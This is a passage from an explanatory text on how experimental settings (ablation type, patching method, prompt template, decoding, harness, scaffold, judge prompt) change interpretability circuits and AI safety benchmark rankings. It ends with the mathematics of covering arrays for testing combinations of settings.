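The 64-bit test can't reveal a fault that the wrapper and the original share, such as the one in Gemma 4, because their outputs would agree. It also runs under settings that few researchers use for large models, so it may miss a bug in a fast attention routine or a 16-bit calculation.

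### Settings in activation patching

Even with correct software, interpretability results depend on how researchers design the experiment. A common method, activation patching, tests whether part of a model matters for a task. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
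2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as one about the Colosseum.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one part's activation with the saved one.

If the model answers "Paris" again in the third run, the patched part probably carries relevant information. The effect can be measured with the logit difference, which is the raw score for "Paris" minus the raw score for "Rome". If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, then patching has restored (1 − (−2))/(4 − (−2)) = 50% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

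Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt the prompt. One swaps the key words for similar ones, and the other adds random noise to the vectors for those words. When GPT-2 XL was recalling facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier research had taken as evidence of where the model retrieves facts. Swapping words produced no noticeable peak. Across the variations they tried, noise gave peaks two to five times higher than swapping words did.

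The two methods also identified different attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The task was to complete sentences like "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to" with the other name, "Ann". Earlier research had found three "name mover" heads that copy this name and two "duplicate token" heads that respond to the repeated one. When effects were measured by the probability of the right answer, swapping words identified one name mover and no duplicate-token heads, while adding noise identified no name movers and one duplicate-token head.

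Noise made one duplicate-token head appear to hurt performance, although earlier evidence indicates that the head helps. The head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise, which suggests that the noise had disrupted the mechanism under study. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words but don't dismiss the results from noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave sharper peaks than noise did.

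They also recommend the logit difference over probability, because probability can miss components that hurt performance. If the right answer has a probability of 2% on the corrupted prompt, restoring a harmful component can lower that probability by at most two percentage points, while the logit difference has no lower limit.

### What to put in place of a missing part

After finding the important parts, researchers often propose a circuit, a small part of the model that they think performs the task. To test it, they replace the activations outside the circuit, which is called ablation, and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit's faithfulness is the percentage of the full model's performance that it preserves.

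In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices in a test of circuit faithfulness, including what to replace, what to replace it with and at which tokens. Their examples allow 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations, although some make little sense. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same combination. They found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor differences in the test.

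The choice between mean and zero ablation can change how faithful a circuit appears. Suppose a model's score for the right answer is 4. A part inside the proposed circuit contributes 1, and a part outside it contributes 3 on every prompt. Mean ablation replaces the outside part with its average, which is still 3, so the circuit appears 100% faithful. Zero ablation removes that contribution, leaving a score of 1, so the circuit appears 25% faithful. Both calculations are correct. Mean ablation tests whether the circuit explains what varies between prompts, while zero ablation also tests whether the circuit can produce the score without the constant contribution.

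Zero may be an unusual value for the ablated part of the model, so zero ablation may make the rest of the network respond in unusual ways. Miller and colleagues consider it more principled to replace activations with averages or with activations from other prompts. They conclude that the ablation helps define the task a circuit has to perform, so a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher states how they obtained it.

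### How much circuits change with the settings

Patching every part separately is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. Each estimate is the change in an activation times the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. For example, if the output is *a*² and *a* rises from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

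*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of this error to curvature in the rest of the network, rather than in the part being patched. It proposes a reliability score, the size of the leading missing term divided by the size of the estimate. In the example, both are 4, so the score is 1, a sign that the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the missing term to the estimate gives the correct answer, 8. In the paper's tests on larger models, a multi-step version of this correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

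*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measures how much such methods change the circuits researchers find. It focuses on EAP-IG, which scores the connections between parts of a model using gradients averaged over several points between the clean and corrupted activations. The experiments cover three language tasks and three models (GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters).

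The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Across 100 random resamples of the data with the settings fixed, the average overlap was 0.56. With that overlap, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

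The next experiment kept the data fixed and varied the settings. The table shows results for the instruction-trained Llama model on a task where it must complete a date with a later year. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs. The shared counts are calculated from the published sizes and overlaps.

| Gradient method | Scores combined by | Replacement | Connections | Shared with first circuit | Overlap | Circuit error |
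|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average | 28 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted | 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Clean-corrupted | Sum | Corrupted | 16 | 13 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted | 23 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average by position | 33 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted | 17 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

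Méloux and colleagues emphasize the last row, where two changes from the first circuit reduced the overlap to 0.09. Different sizes account for part of this, since a circuit of 10 connections can't overlap with one of 28 by more than 0.36. In the second row, switching only the replacement gave a circuit that lies entirely inside the first one, so those two settings differ only in how many connections they keep. The median circuit shares at most three connections with that smaller circuit, so switching from sum to median caused most of the difference. The table doesn't show whether the two changes interact, because no row combines the median with average replacement.

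Six of the seven circuits have nearly the same error, so the error can't show which of them is right. Several sets of connections may reproduce the model's behavior about equally well.

The paper's lowest overlap, 0.07, is weaker evidence. It comes from the name-completion task, where two circuits with nine and six connections had only one connection in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither explained its behavior well.

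Some of the instability comes from the model itself. In exact calculations on GPT-2, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. The faster EAP estimates often varied by more than their average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation, but a connection just above the cutoff for keeping it in one sample can still fall below it in the next. The Jaccard index gives these borderline connections the same weight as the strongest ones, so a stable core of connections might exist even where overlap is low.

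Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples, though they describe this threshold as tentative. They also recommend testing other settings and disclosing when a result appears under only some of them.

### Which differences are defects

If a setting should not affect the result but does, something is wrong. For example, a cache should affect only speed. Zero and mean ablation, however, can give different results without any error.

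| Difference | Type |
|---|---|
| Script changes only one prompt under `transformers` 4.54 | Bug in the experiment's code |
| Bloom's output changes with the cache | Bug in the library |
| Prompts give different results in a batch in circuit-tracer | Probably a bug, cause unconfirmed |
| Probe trained on original activations and used on centered ones | Misconfiguration |
| Tuned lens counts a folded normalization twice | Misconfiguration |
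| Zero or mean ablation | Analysis choice |
| Word swapping or noise | Analysis choice, with some evidence against noise |
| Sum or median of connection scores | Analysis choice |
| Attribution patching differs from activation patching | Approximation error |

Approximation error doesn't fit the other types. The code works as intended, but the faster method only estimates the correct value. A researcher can check the estimate by patching the most important parts directly.

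Trying several settings and reporting only the most attractive result can mislead readers. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) disclosed such a selection in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, where they tested whether training models to use fewer attention connections made their circuits smaller. For each model, they tried zero and mean ablation and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits. They applied the same rule to the original models, which makes the comparison fairer, but the two models in a comparison could end up with different ablations. Reporting both results for each model would show how much of the reduction depends on the choice of ablation.

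## Experiments that vary the settings of safety evaluations

A safety benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Claims that one model is safer than another are often based on benchmark scores from a single configuration. Several research teams have tested such claims by running the same models on the same questions under many configurations. They record every score, so they can find differences that no user would have noticed or reported.

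### A grid of 612 scores

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compared three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest tests whether a model refuses harmless requests.

They varied four settings:

- Prompt template: minimal, with a role description, with detailed instructions, or with a request to reason step by step.
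- Decoding, the rule for picking each token: always the most probable one, slightly random, or more random.
- Worked examples in the prompt: none, three or five.
- Scoring: by written answer or by probability.

With written answers, the model generates text and a program extracts the answer from it. With probability scoring, the program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer option and picks the most probable one. Random decoding doesn't affect those probabilities, so probability scoring needs only one decoding setting. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations with written answers and 4 × 3 = 12 with probability scoring, or 48 in total. CrowS-Pairs allows only the 12 with probability scoring. For three models, that makes 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 scores, each based on just under 300 questions.

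### How often the verdict flips

To compare models A and B on a benchmark, count the configurations in which A scores higher (*N*₊) and those in which B does (*N*₋). If |*C*| is the total number of configurations, the flip rate is

min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / |*C*|.

Suppose A scores higher in 30 of 48 configurations, B scores higher in 15, and they tie in 3. The flip rate is 15/48, or 31%. If two laboratories each picked a different configuration at random, they would reach opposite verdicts about 40% of the time (2 × 30 × 15 out of 48 × 47). The flip rate is 0 if only one of them ever scores higher, and it can't exceed 50%.

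The table shows the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models and how many of the six possible orderings of the models occurred.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Written answers only | Probability scoring only | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 5 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 5 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 6 |
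| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | – | 25.0% | 3 |

On every benchmark, changing the configuration reversed the ranking of at least one pair of models. On XSTest, all six possible orderings of the three models occurred, so someone free to choose the configuration could have ranked any of them first. XSTest can have the most orderings and still have a fairly low flip rate because an ordering counts even if only one configuration produces it. Without the more random decoding, five orderings remain.

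Part of the instability on TruthfulQA comes from mixing two scoring methods that measure different things. With the minimal template and no examples, Yi ranked first when scored on its written answers and last when scored by comparing probabilities. The three models ranked in the same order in all 12 configurations that used probability scoring.

The flip rate counts a lead of one correct answer out of 295 the same as a lead of 100, so two similar models can have a high flip rate even if the settings barely matter. This may explain some of the flips on ToxiGen, where the models' average scores were within six points of one another, but it can't explain the changes on TruthfulQA, where Qwen's score ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%.

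The rate also depends on which values the researchers include. Dropping the step-by-step template and the more random decoding lowers the TruthfulQA figure to 40.7% but raises the ToxiGen figure to 44.4%. Li, Fan and Zhuang fixed their list of values before running the analysis, and they don't claim it represents common practice.

### Effects that need several settings at once

A full grid can separate the effect of each setting from the effects of combinations. Among the XSTest scores for written answers, 9% of the variation came from the choice of model and 22% from the template, decoding and examples acting separately. Another 54% came from pairs of these factors acting together. On the other three benchmarks with written answers, such interactions accounted for 41% to 48%. These percentages are rough because the grid has only three models, but they suggest that changing one setting at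 a time would miss much of the variation.

A check on numerical precision gives a clearer example. The main grid stored the models' weights in a 4-bit format to fit them on consumer graphics cards. The team reran 54 of the scores with 16-bit weights. The median change was 1.7 percentage points, but Yi's score on XSTest fell by 20.7 points, from 70.5% to 49.8%, in one configuration. Only five of the 54 scores changed by more than 5 points, so the limits for the other three Yi configurations on XSTest are known:

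| Template | Written answers | Probability scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | At most 5 points | 20.7 points |
| Detailed | At most 5 points | At most 5 points |

On XSTest, changing the precision had a large effect only for Yi, and only when the minimal template was combined with probability scoring. Neither of the other models changed by more than 5 points. A researcher who had tested Yi only with the detailed template, or only with written answers, would have concluded that precision hardly matters for it on this benchmark.

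The cause is unknown. Yi's ToxiGen score also fell sharply with the same template and scoring method, from 71.9% to 53.9%. On both benchmarks, the lowest score of all three models in the main grid was 50.5%, which is probably what a model gets by giving the same answer to every question. The 16-bit version of Yi may have given the same answer to almost every question, because of either a software fault or a real weakness of the model. The ranking did not reveal the problem, since the order of the three models stayed the same in both cases. The 4-bit and 16-bit rankings differed in only one of all 18 comparisons.

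### The same test in three harnesses

Li, Fan and Zhuang also ran Qwen in three widely used evaluation harnesses with the same nominal settings: 16-bit weights, no examples in the prompt, 300 questions and the same random seed.

| Harness | What it compares on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA score | BBQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Probabilities of the full answers | 46.0% | Not included |
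| HELM | Probabilities of texts that join the question and options | 61.7% | 91.0% |
| Inspect | Probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D | 67.7% | 68.3% |

The scores differ by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and by 22.7 points on BBQ, which only two of the harnesses include.

The three harnesses differ in several ways at once. They compare different texts, as the table shows, and a full answer can have a low probability because it is long or oddly worded, even if the model would pick its letter. The harnesses also wrap the questions in different standard wording and may have drawn different samples of 300 questions. Li, Fan and Zhuang therefore describe the implementations as non-equivalent and don't attribute the gap to any single factor. Isolating one would require editing the test definitions inside each harness and removing the differences one by one.

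A published list of settings may therefore not be enough to reproduce a score. Another laboratory would also need to know which harness and version were used and how that harness defined the test.

### A pre-registered study of agent scaffolds

Many applications run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times, gives it tools or splits up its task. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how scaffolds change safety scores. Gringras pre-registered the study by publishing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the most striking.

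Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 2,617 questions in four ways:

- Direct: the model answers in a single call.
- ReAct: the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first may revise it.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the results.

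The questions came from TruthfulQA, BBQ, a test of sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions), and a mixture of requests that a model should answer and requests it should refuse. After exclusions, 60,112 responses remained.

Direct calls gave safe responses 75.9% of the time. ReAct and multi-agent each lowered this by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

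These averages conceal large interactions. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points but raised the score on the mixed requests by 8.4. Its effect also depended on the model:

| Model | Change under map-reduce, all benchmarks | Change in resistance to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
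| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | No valid data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 |

The average change in resistance to sycophancy was 0.4 points, because the large changes in Opus and Llama nearly canceled out. A developer who relied on that average would badly misjudge the effect on either model.

Multi-agent also had a small average effect that hid a large drop in accuracy on some BBQ questions. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the accompanying passage answers. It rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions that the passage doesn't answer, where the correct response is to say so.

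The wording of the scaffold's internal prompts may be responsible. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the instructions. Neutral instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, while forceful instructions to check for bias lowered it by 2.3 to 22.0 points in all six. The term "scaffold" therefore covers several settings, as "harness" does.

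### The missing answer options

Most of the questions in the scaffold study were multiple choice, and map-reduce often left the answer options out of the worker prompts. For example, a question might ask which of two people in a passage was forgetful, with "not enough information" as the third option. A worker might receive only "Who was forgetful?", with no indication that "not enough information" is an acceptable answer. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold and found markers for answer options in 75 of the original prompts but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. The final call still received the whole question.

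Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt and tested five models on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table shows the number of safe or correct answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
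| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For Opus, map-reduce lost 32 answers, and restoring the options recovered 29 of them. The percentages are uncertain, especially for GPT-5.2, where the 95% interval is 4% to 67%. They also don't isolate the effect of the missing options, because the new prompts included an instruction for the workers to consider the options.

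Anyone who used this scaffold to answer multiple-choice questions would see this loss. But it is weak evidence that map-reduce makes models less safe, because for four of the five models a large part of the loss disappeared once the workers could see the answer choices. Leaving out the choices is a design flaw in a scaffold meant for multiple-choice questions, and it doesn't apply to open questions, which have no choices to leave out.

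A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Resistance to sycophancy rose from 33.7% to 53.3% in the open-ended version, and the best model changed from GPT-5.2 to Opus. Another model judged the open-ended answers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of format and scoring. Gringras's earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave a gap of 16.2 points between the two formats on BBQ, while the revised paper gives 4.8. Only the multiple-choice score changed between the two accounts.

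### Evidence from other and stronger models

The models in the 612-score grid were small by 2026 standards, and the grid used a single sample of questions from each benchmark. To partly check the sample, Li, Fan and Zhuang repeated four TruthfulQA configurations on three random subsets, each containing 80% of the questions. Scores typically varied by about 1.5 points between subsets, and the order of the models stayed the same apart from one tie. This is a weak test because any two subsets share at least three quarters of their questions.

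They also ran four configurations on larger versions of two of the models. From the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to the 32-billion-parameter version, the range of XSTest scores shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8, but the range of TruthfulQA scores grew from 49.4 points to 63.1. Yi showed the same pattern.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole grid on a leading model, but narrower experiments have had similar results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected responses from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, to 400 harmful requests. One judge model then scored the same responses with 12 differently worded prompts, all based on the same definition of harm. Depending on the prompt, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1.

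Most of this sensitivity came from copyright requests. Their judged rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in each of the other six categories. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it could move the overall rate by about 10 points, while the other categories together could move it by less than 3. The results are therefore much less worrying for chemical and biological requests, where the rate moved by 4.3 points.

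DeepSeek V3 remained the least safe model under all 12 prompts, but models in the middle of the ranking changed order. By the published rates, GLM-5 looked less safe than Sonnet 4.6 under nine prompts and safer under two, with one tie. That flip rate of 2/12, or 17%, is the highest for any pair of these models. It is lower than the highest rates in the 612-score grid, as expected when only the judge's prompt varies.

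Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, found a similar pattern in 13 open models. They took the questions from five benchmarks and scored every response with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one model adapted for finance moved nine places. Changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the questions did, although they call this comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

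Randomness in decoding can also affect large models' results. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a simulated insider-trading test of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Changing the temperature, which controls that randomness, moved one model's result by up to 48 points. Repeated runs at a fixed temperature differed by only 3 to 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 48-point change.

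*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) provides some further evidence that scaffolds affect models differently. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7 to the top score on one measure but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. The experiment had 180 results spread over three models and four scaffolds, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

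Tests of ability suggest a limit to how much such settings matter. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the software around an agent can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark. But across the benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst agent software. Both results can hold if changing the software can reorder models with similar scores but rarely lifts a weak model above a strong one.

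### What a full grid adds to bug reports

Unlike a bug report, a grid includes the configurations that worked as well as those that failed, so a researcher can calculate a failure rate and see which settings affect the outcome. A researcher who saw Yi's drop on XSTest without the neighboring configurations would probably have blamed precision alone.

Testing different combinations of two parts of a test can also show which part caused an odd result. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97.4% of responses unsafe. Its questions might have been unusually provocative, or its scoring unusually strict. The other four scoring methods rated only 12% to 45% of the responses to the same questions unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scoring method also gave very high rates on the other benchmarks' questions, so the 97.4% was mainly due to the scoring.

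The rate from a grid isn't the rate in practice, because a grid gives every configuration equal weight, however rarely anyone uses it. A grid also can't show the effect of a setting that its designers held fixed. The number of runs grows quickly (four settings took 1,764, including repeats for random decoding), so testers look for smaller sets of configurations that still cover the important combinations.

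### When a changed score points to a defect

When a score changes across a grid of settings, the cause could be a bug, a misconfiguration, an analysis choice or chance. The experiments in this section contained examples of each.

An early version of the *SafetyRepro* code cut off the end of any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens. This removed the question, but the program still recorded a score for the model's answer. Prompts with five worked examples were the most likely to exceed the limit. Correcting this and seven other bugs changed one score by 51 points, although the average change with five examples was only 1.6 points. Before the correction, the missing questions would have made a model in the grid seem sensitive to the number of examples.

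A bug may also leave the scores unchanged. Another of the eight bugs reversed the direction of the stereotype in 84% of the CrowS-Pairs items, but the main scores stayed the same because they measured only the size of the bias.

By reading the prompts and responses, Gringras found two bugs whose effects had looked like discoveries. The first was in a side test of commercial agent software, where the scoring program was supposed to find the letter of the chosen answer but sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer. Fixing this reduced the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. Reanalyzing the data in many different ways had not exposed the bug. The second bug left the answer options out of the BBQ prompt, so no model ever chose "unknown", which looked like strong bias.

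The main scaffold study also had misconfigurations. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 2,000 sycophancy responses that were recorded as Gemini 3 Pro's. Gringras excluded them, so the table above has no sycophancy result for Gemini.

Differences between testing sessions can also look like differences between models. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a test of harmful behavior in which an apparent gap of 8.3 points shrank to 0.2 when the researchers measured both sides in the same session. If they can't test everything at once, they now remeasure the original model in each session.

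After ruling out such causes, a researcher has to decide whether the two configurations should have agreed. Two differently worded judge prompts may both be reasonable, and Zhang notes that their disagreement shows only that the benchmark is under-specified. To learn which prompt is more accurate, the researcher would have to compare each prompt's verdicts with human judgments of the same responses.

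## The mathematics of covering combinations of settings

Testing every combination of settings in the ten-option GPT-2 script would take 1,024 runs. Far fewer runs are enough to find a fault that depends on only two of the options, because each run tests many pairs of settings at once.

A set of runs has t-way coverage if every combination of values of any *t* options occurs in at least one run. With *k* options, there are C(*k*, *t*) = *k*!/(*t*!(*k* − *t*)!) ways to choose *t* of them. If each option has *v* values, any *t* options have *v*ᵗ combinations of values, so the runs have to cover

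C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ

combinations in total. For pairwise coverage (*t* = 2) of ten on/off options, this is 45 × 4 = 180 pairs of settings. Each run sets all ten options and therefore covers 45 of the 180. A table of runs with t-way coverage is a covering array.

### Six runs for ten options

The array below covers all 180 pairs in six runs (1 means on, 0 means off).

| Run | Batching | Position correction | Reduced precision | GPU | Weight processing | Fast attention | Template | Start token | Averaging | Rescaling | Output |
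|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Correct |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| **3** | **1** | **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **Wrong** |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Correct |

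*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the construction and credits it to Kleitman and Spencer. Every option is on in run 1. Each option is also on in exactly two of the other five runs, and no two options share the same pair of runs. Five runs give C(5, 2) = 10 pairs, one for each of ten options.

To check the coverage, take any two options, A and B:

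- Both are on in run 1.
- Among runs 2 to 6, each is on twice but not in the same two runs. A is therefore on in some run where B is off, and B is on in some run where A is off.
- Together, they are on in at most four of runs 2 to 6, so at least one run has both off.

Run 3 triggers the padding fault because it has batching on and position correction off. The eleven runs that changed one option at a time never included this combination. The array includes it whether or not anyone suspects those two options.

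Five runs are too few to cover every pair of settings for ten options. Each option divides the runs into two sets, those with it on and those with it off. If every run with A on also had B on, the array would never test A on with B off. The same reasoning applies to the "off" sets, so none of the 20 sets for ten options can lie inside another. Sperner's lemma, a standard result in combinatorics, allows at most 10 such sets with five runs and 20 with six.

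### How the number of runs grows

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact minimum number of runs needed to cover every pair of settings among *k* on/off options. It is the smallest *n* for which C(*n* − 1, ⌈*n*/2⌉) is at least *k*, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Six runs can cover 10 options, eight can cover 35, ten can cover 126 and twelve can cover 462. Adding two runs multiplies the number of options covered by almost four, so the number of runs grows roughly with the logarithm of *k*. Eighteen runs can cover 24,310 options, which would be enough for the 16,490 that Abal and colleagues counted in Linux if those were all on/off and could be combined freely.

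Covering larger combinations costs more. For ten on/off options, Lawrence and colleagues' table gives these minimums, with a range where the exact number is unknown:

| *t* | Combinations to cover | Fewest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 180 | 6 |
| 3 | 960 | 12 |
| 4 | 3,360 | 24 |
| 5 | 8,064 | 48–56 |
| 6 | 13,440 | 96–116 |

The number of runs about doubles each time *t* increases by one, starting from *t* = 2. In an array that covers all triples of settings of ten options, the runs with batching on must contain every pair of settings of the other nine options, and so must the runs with batching off. Covering the triples of ten options therefore takes at least twice as many runs as covering the pairs of nine.

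Options with many values are the most expensive. Any *t* options with *v* values each have *v*ᵗ combinations, and no run can contain two of them, so an array needs at least *v*ᵗ runs. Kuhn and colleagues describe the overall growth as proportional to *v*ᵗ log *k*. They report how many runs their free program ACTS used for ten options:

| Values per option | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
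| 2 | 10 | 20 | 42 |
| 4 | 30 | 151 | 657 |
| 10 | 172 | 2,367 | 29,231 |

A researcher who wants to test ten batch sizes, ten learning rates and so on will therefore have to test only pairs of settings or group the values. For on/off options, larger combinations are practical to test even in big systems. Kuhn and colleagues describe a panel of 34 switches with 17 billion possible settings, for which 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches and 85 do so for any four.

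### How random runs compare

The simplest alternative is to set each option at random. A particular combination of *t* on/off settings, present in 2⁻ᵗ of all configurations, then appears at least once in *n* runs with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)ⁿ.

The chance that six random runs include a particular pair of settings is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%. Six runs would therefore probably catch the padding fault, but on average they would miss 32 of the 180 pairs. A 99% chance of including a particular pair takes 17 runs.

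The difference matters more when there are several faults. If a script has three unrelated faults of degree two, six random runs have about a 56% chance of triggering all three (0.82³), while the array always contains all three combinations.

Covering every pair at random takes longer still, because the last few pairs may not appear for many runs. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiment with ten on/off options, it took 18 random runs. Across their experiments with different numbers of options and values, random testing needed an average of three to four times as many runs as ACTS for full coverage.

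The array's six runs also happen to cover 660 of the 960 triples, or 69%, compared with an average of 55% for six random runs. This advantage isn't guaranteed. Kuhn and colleagues found cases where random runs covered more of the larger combinations than a pairwise array with the same number of runs.

The formula for random runs also shows why arrays grow with the logarithm of *k* for any fixed *t*. With 19 random runs, the average number of missed pairs is 180 × 0.75¹⁹ ≈ 0.76. Because this average is below one, at least one set of 19 runs misses no pairs. Doubling the number of options to 20 raises the number of pairs to 760, but each extra run removes a quarter of the expected misses, so 24 runs are enough by the same argument. For larger *t*, the number of combinations grows like *k*ᵗ, and each run still removes, on average, a fixed share of those that remain.

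A tester could also accept slightly less than full coverage. Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016) proved in *Partial Covering Arrays* that the upper limit on the number of runs needed falls significantly if the tester can leave a small share of the option sets incompletely covered.

### How programs build an array

The six-run construction works only for pairs of on/off options that combine freely. For other cases, testers use programs that build an array step by step. Some add one run at a time, choosing settings that cover as many new combinations as they can find. Others, including those that use the IPOG method, add one option at a time. They first extend the existing runs with values of the new option, then add runs to cover any combinations still missing.

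Suppose such a program has covered options A, B and C in four runs and now adds D. This creates 12 new pairs to cover: D on or off with each setting of A, B and C. The program goes through the runs in order, giving D the value that covers more of the remaining pairs.

| Run | A | B | C | D, picked step by step | D, better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
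| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Runs 1 and 2 cover three new pairs each. In run 3, either value of D would add two pairs, and the program picks 1. In run 4, D = 0 adds two pairs and D = 1 adds only one, so the program picks 0. It has now covered ten of the 12 pairs, but D equals C in every run. The missing pairs are C = 1 with D = 0 and C = 0 with D = 1, which can't share a run, so the program has to add two runs for a total of six.

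Picking D = 1 in run 4 leaves three pairs missing instead of two. Each has D off and one of A, B or C on, so one extra run with A, B and C on and D off covers all three. That makes five runs, the minimum for four options.

This short-sightedness is common. *SeqTG* (2026) tested two widely used programs, PICT and Jenny, on 100 randomly generated problems and found that they used about 40% of their runs to cover the last 10% of pairs. ACTS likewise used ten runs for the ten on/off options when six would have been enough. The four extra runs hardly matter if each takes a minute, but they might if each requires training a model.

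### Settings that cannot be combined

Many programs forbid some combinations of settings. Suppose the script's fast attention routine works only on a GPU. Runs 3 and 5 have fast attention on and the GPU off, so the script would reject them.

If a tester deletes those two runs, the remaining four cover only 144 of the 179 pairs that are still allowed. One of the 35 lost pairs is batching on with position correction off, which only run 3 contained. The remaining runs would all pass, and the tester would miss the fault, even though it does not depend on fast attention or the GPU.

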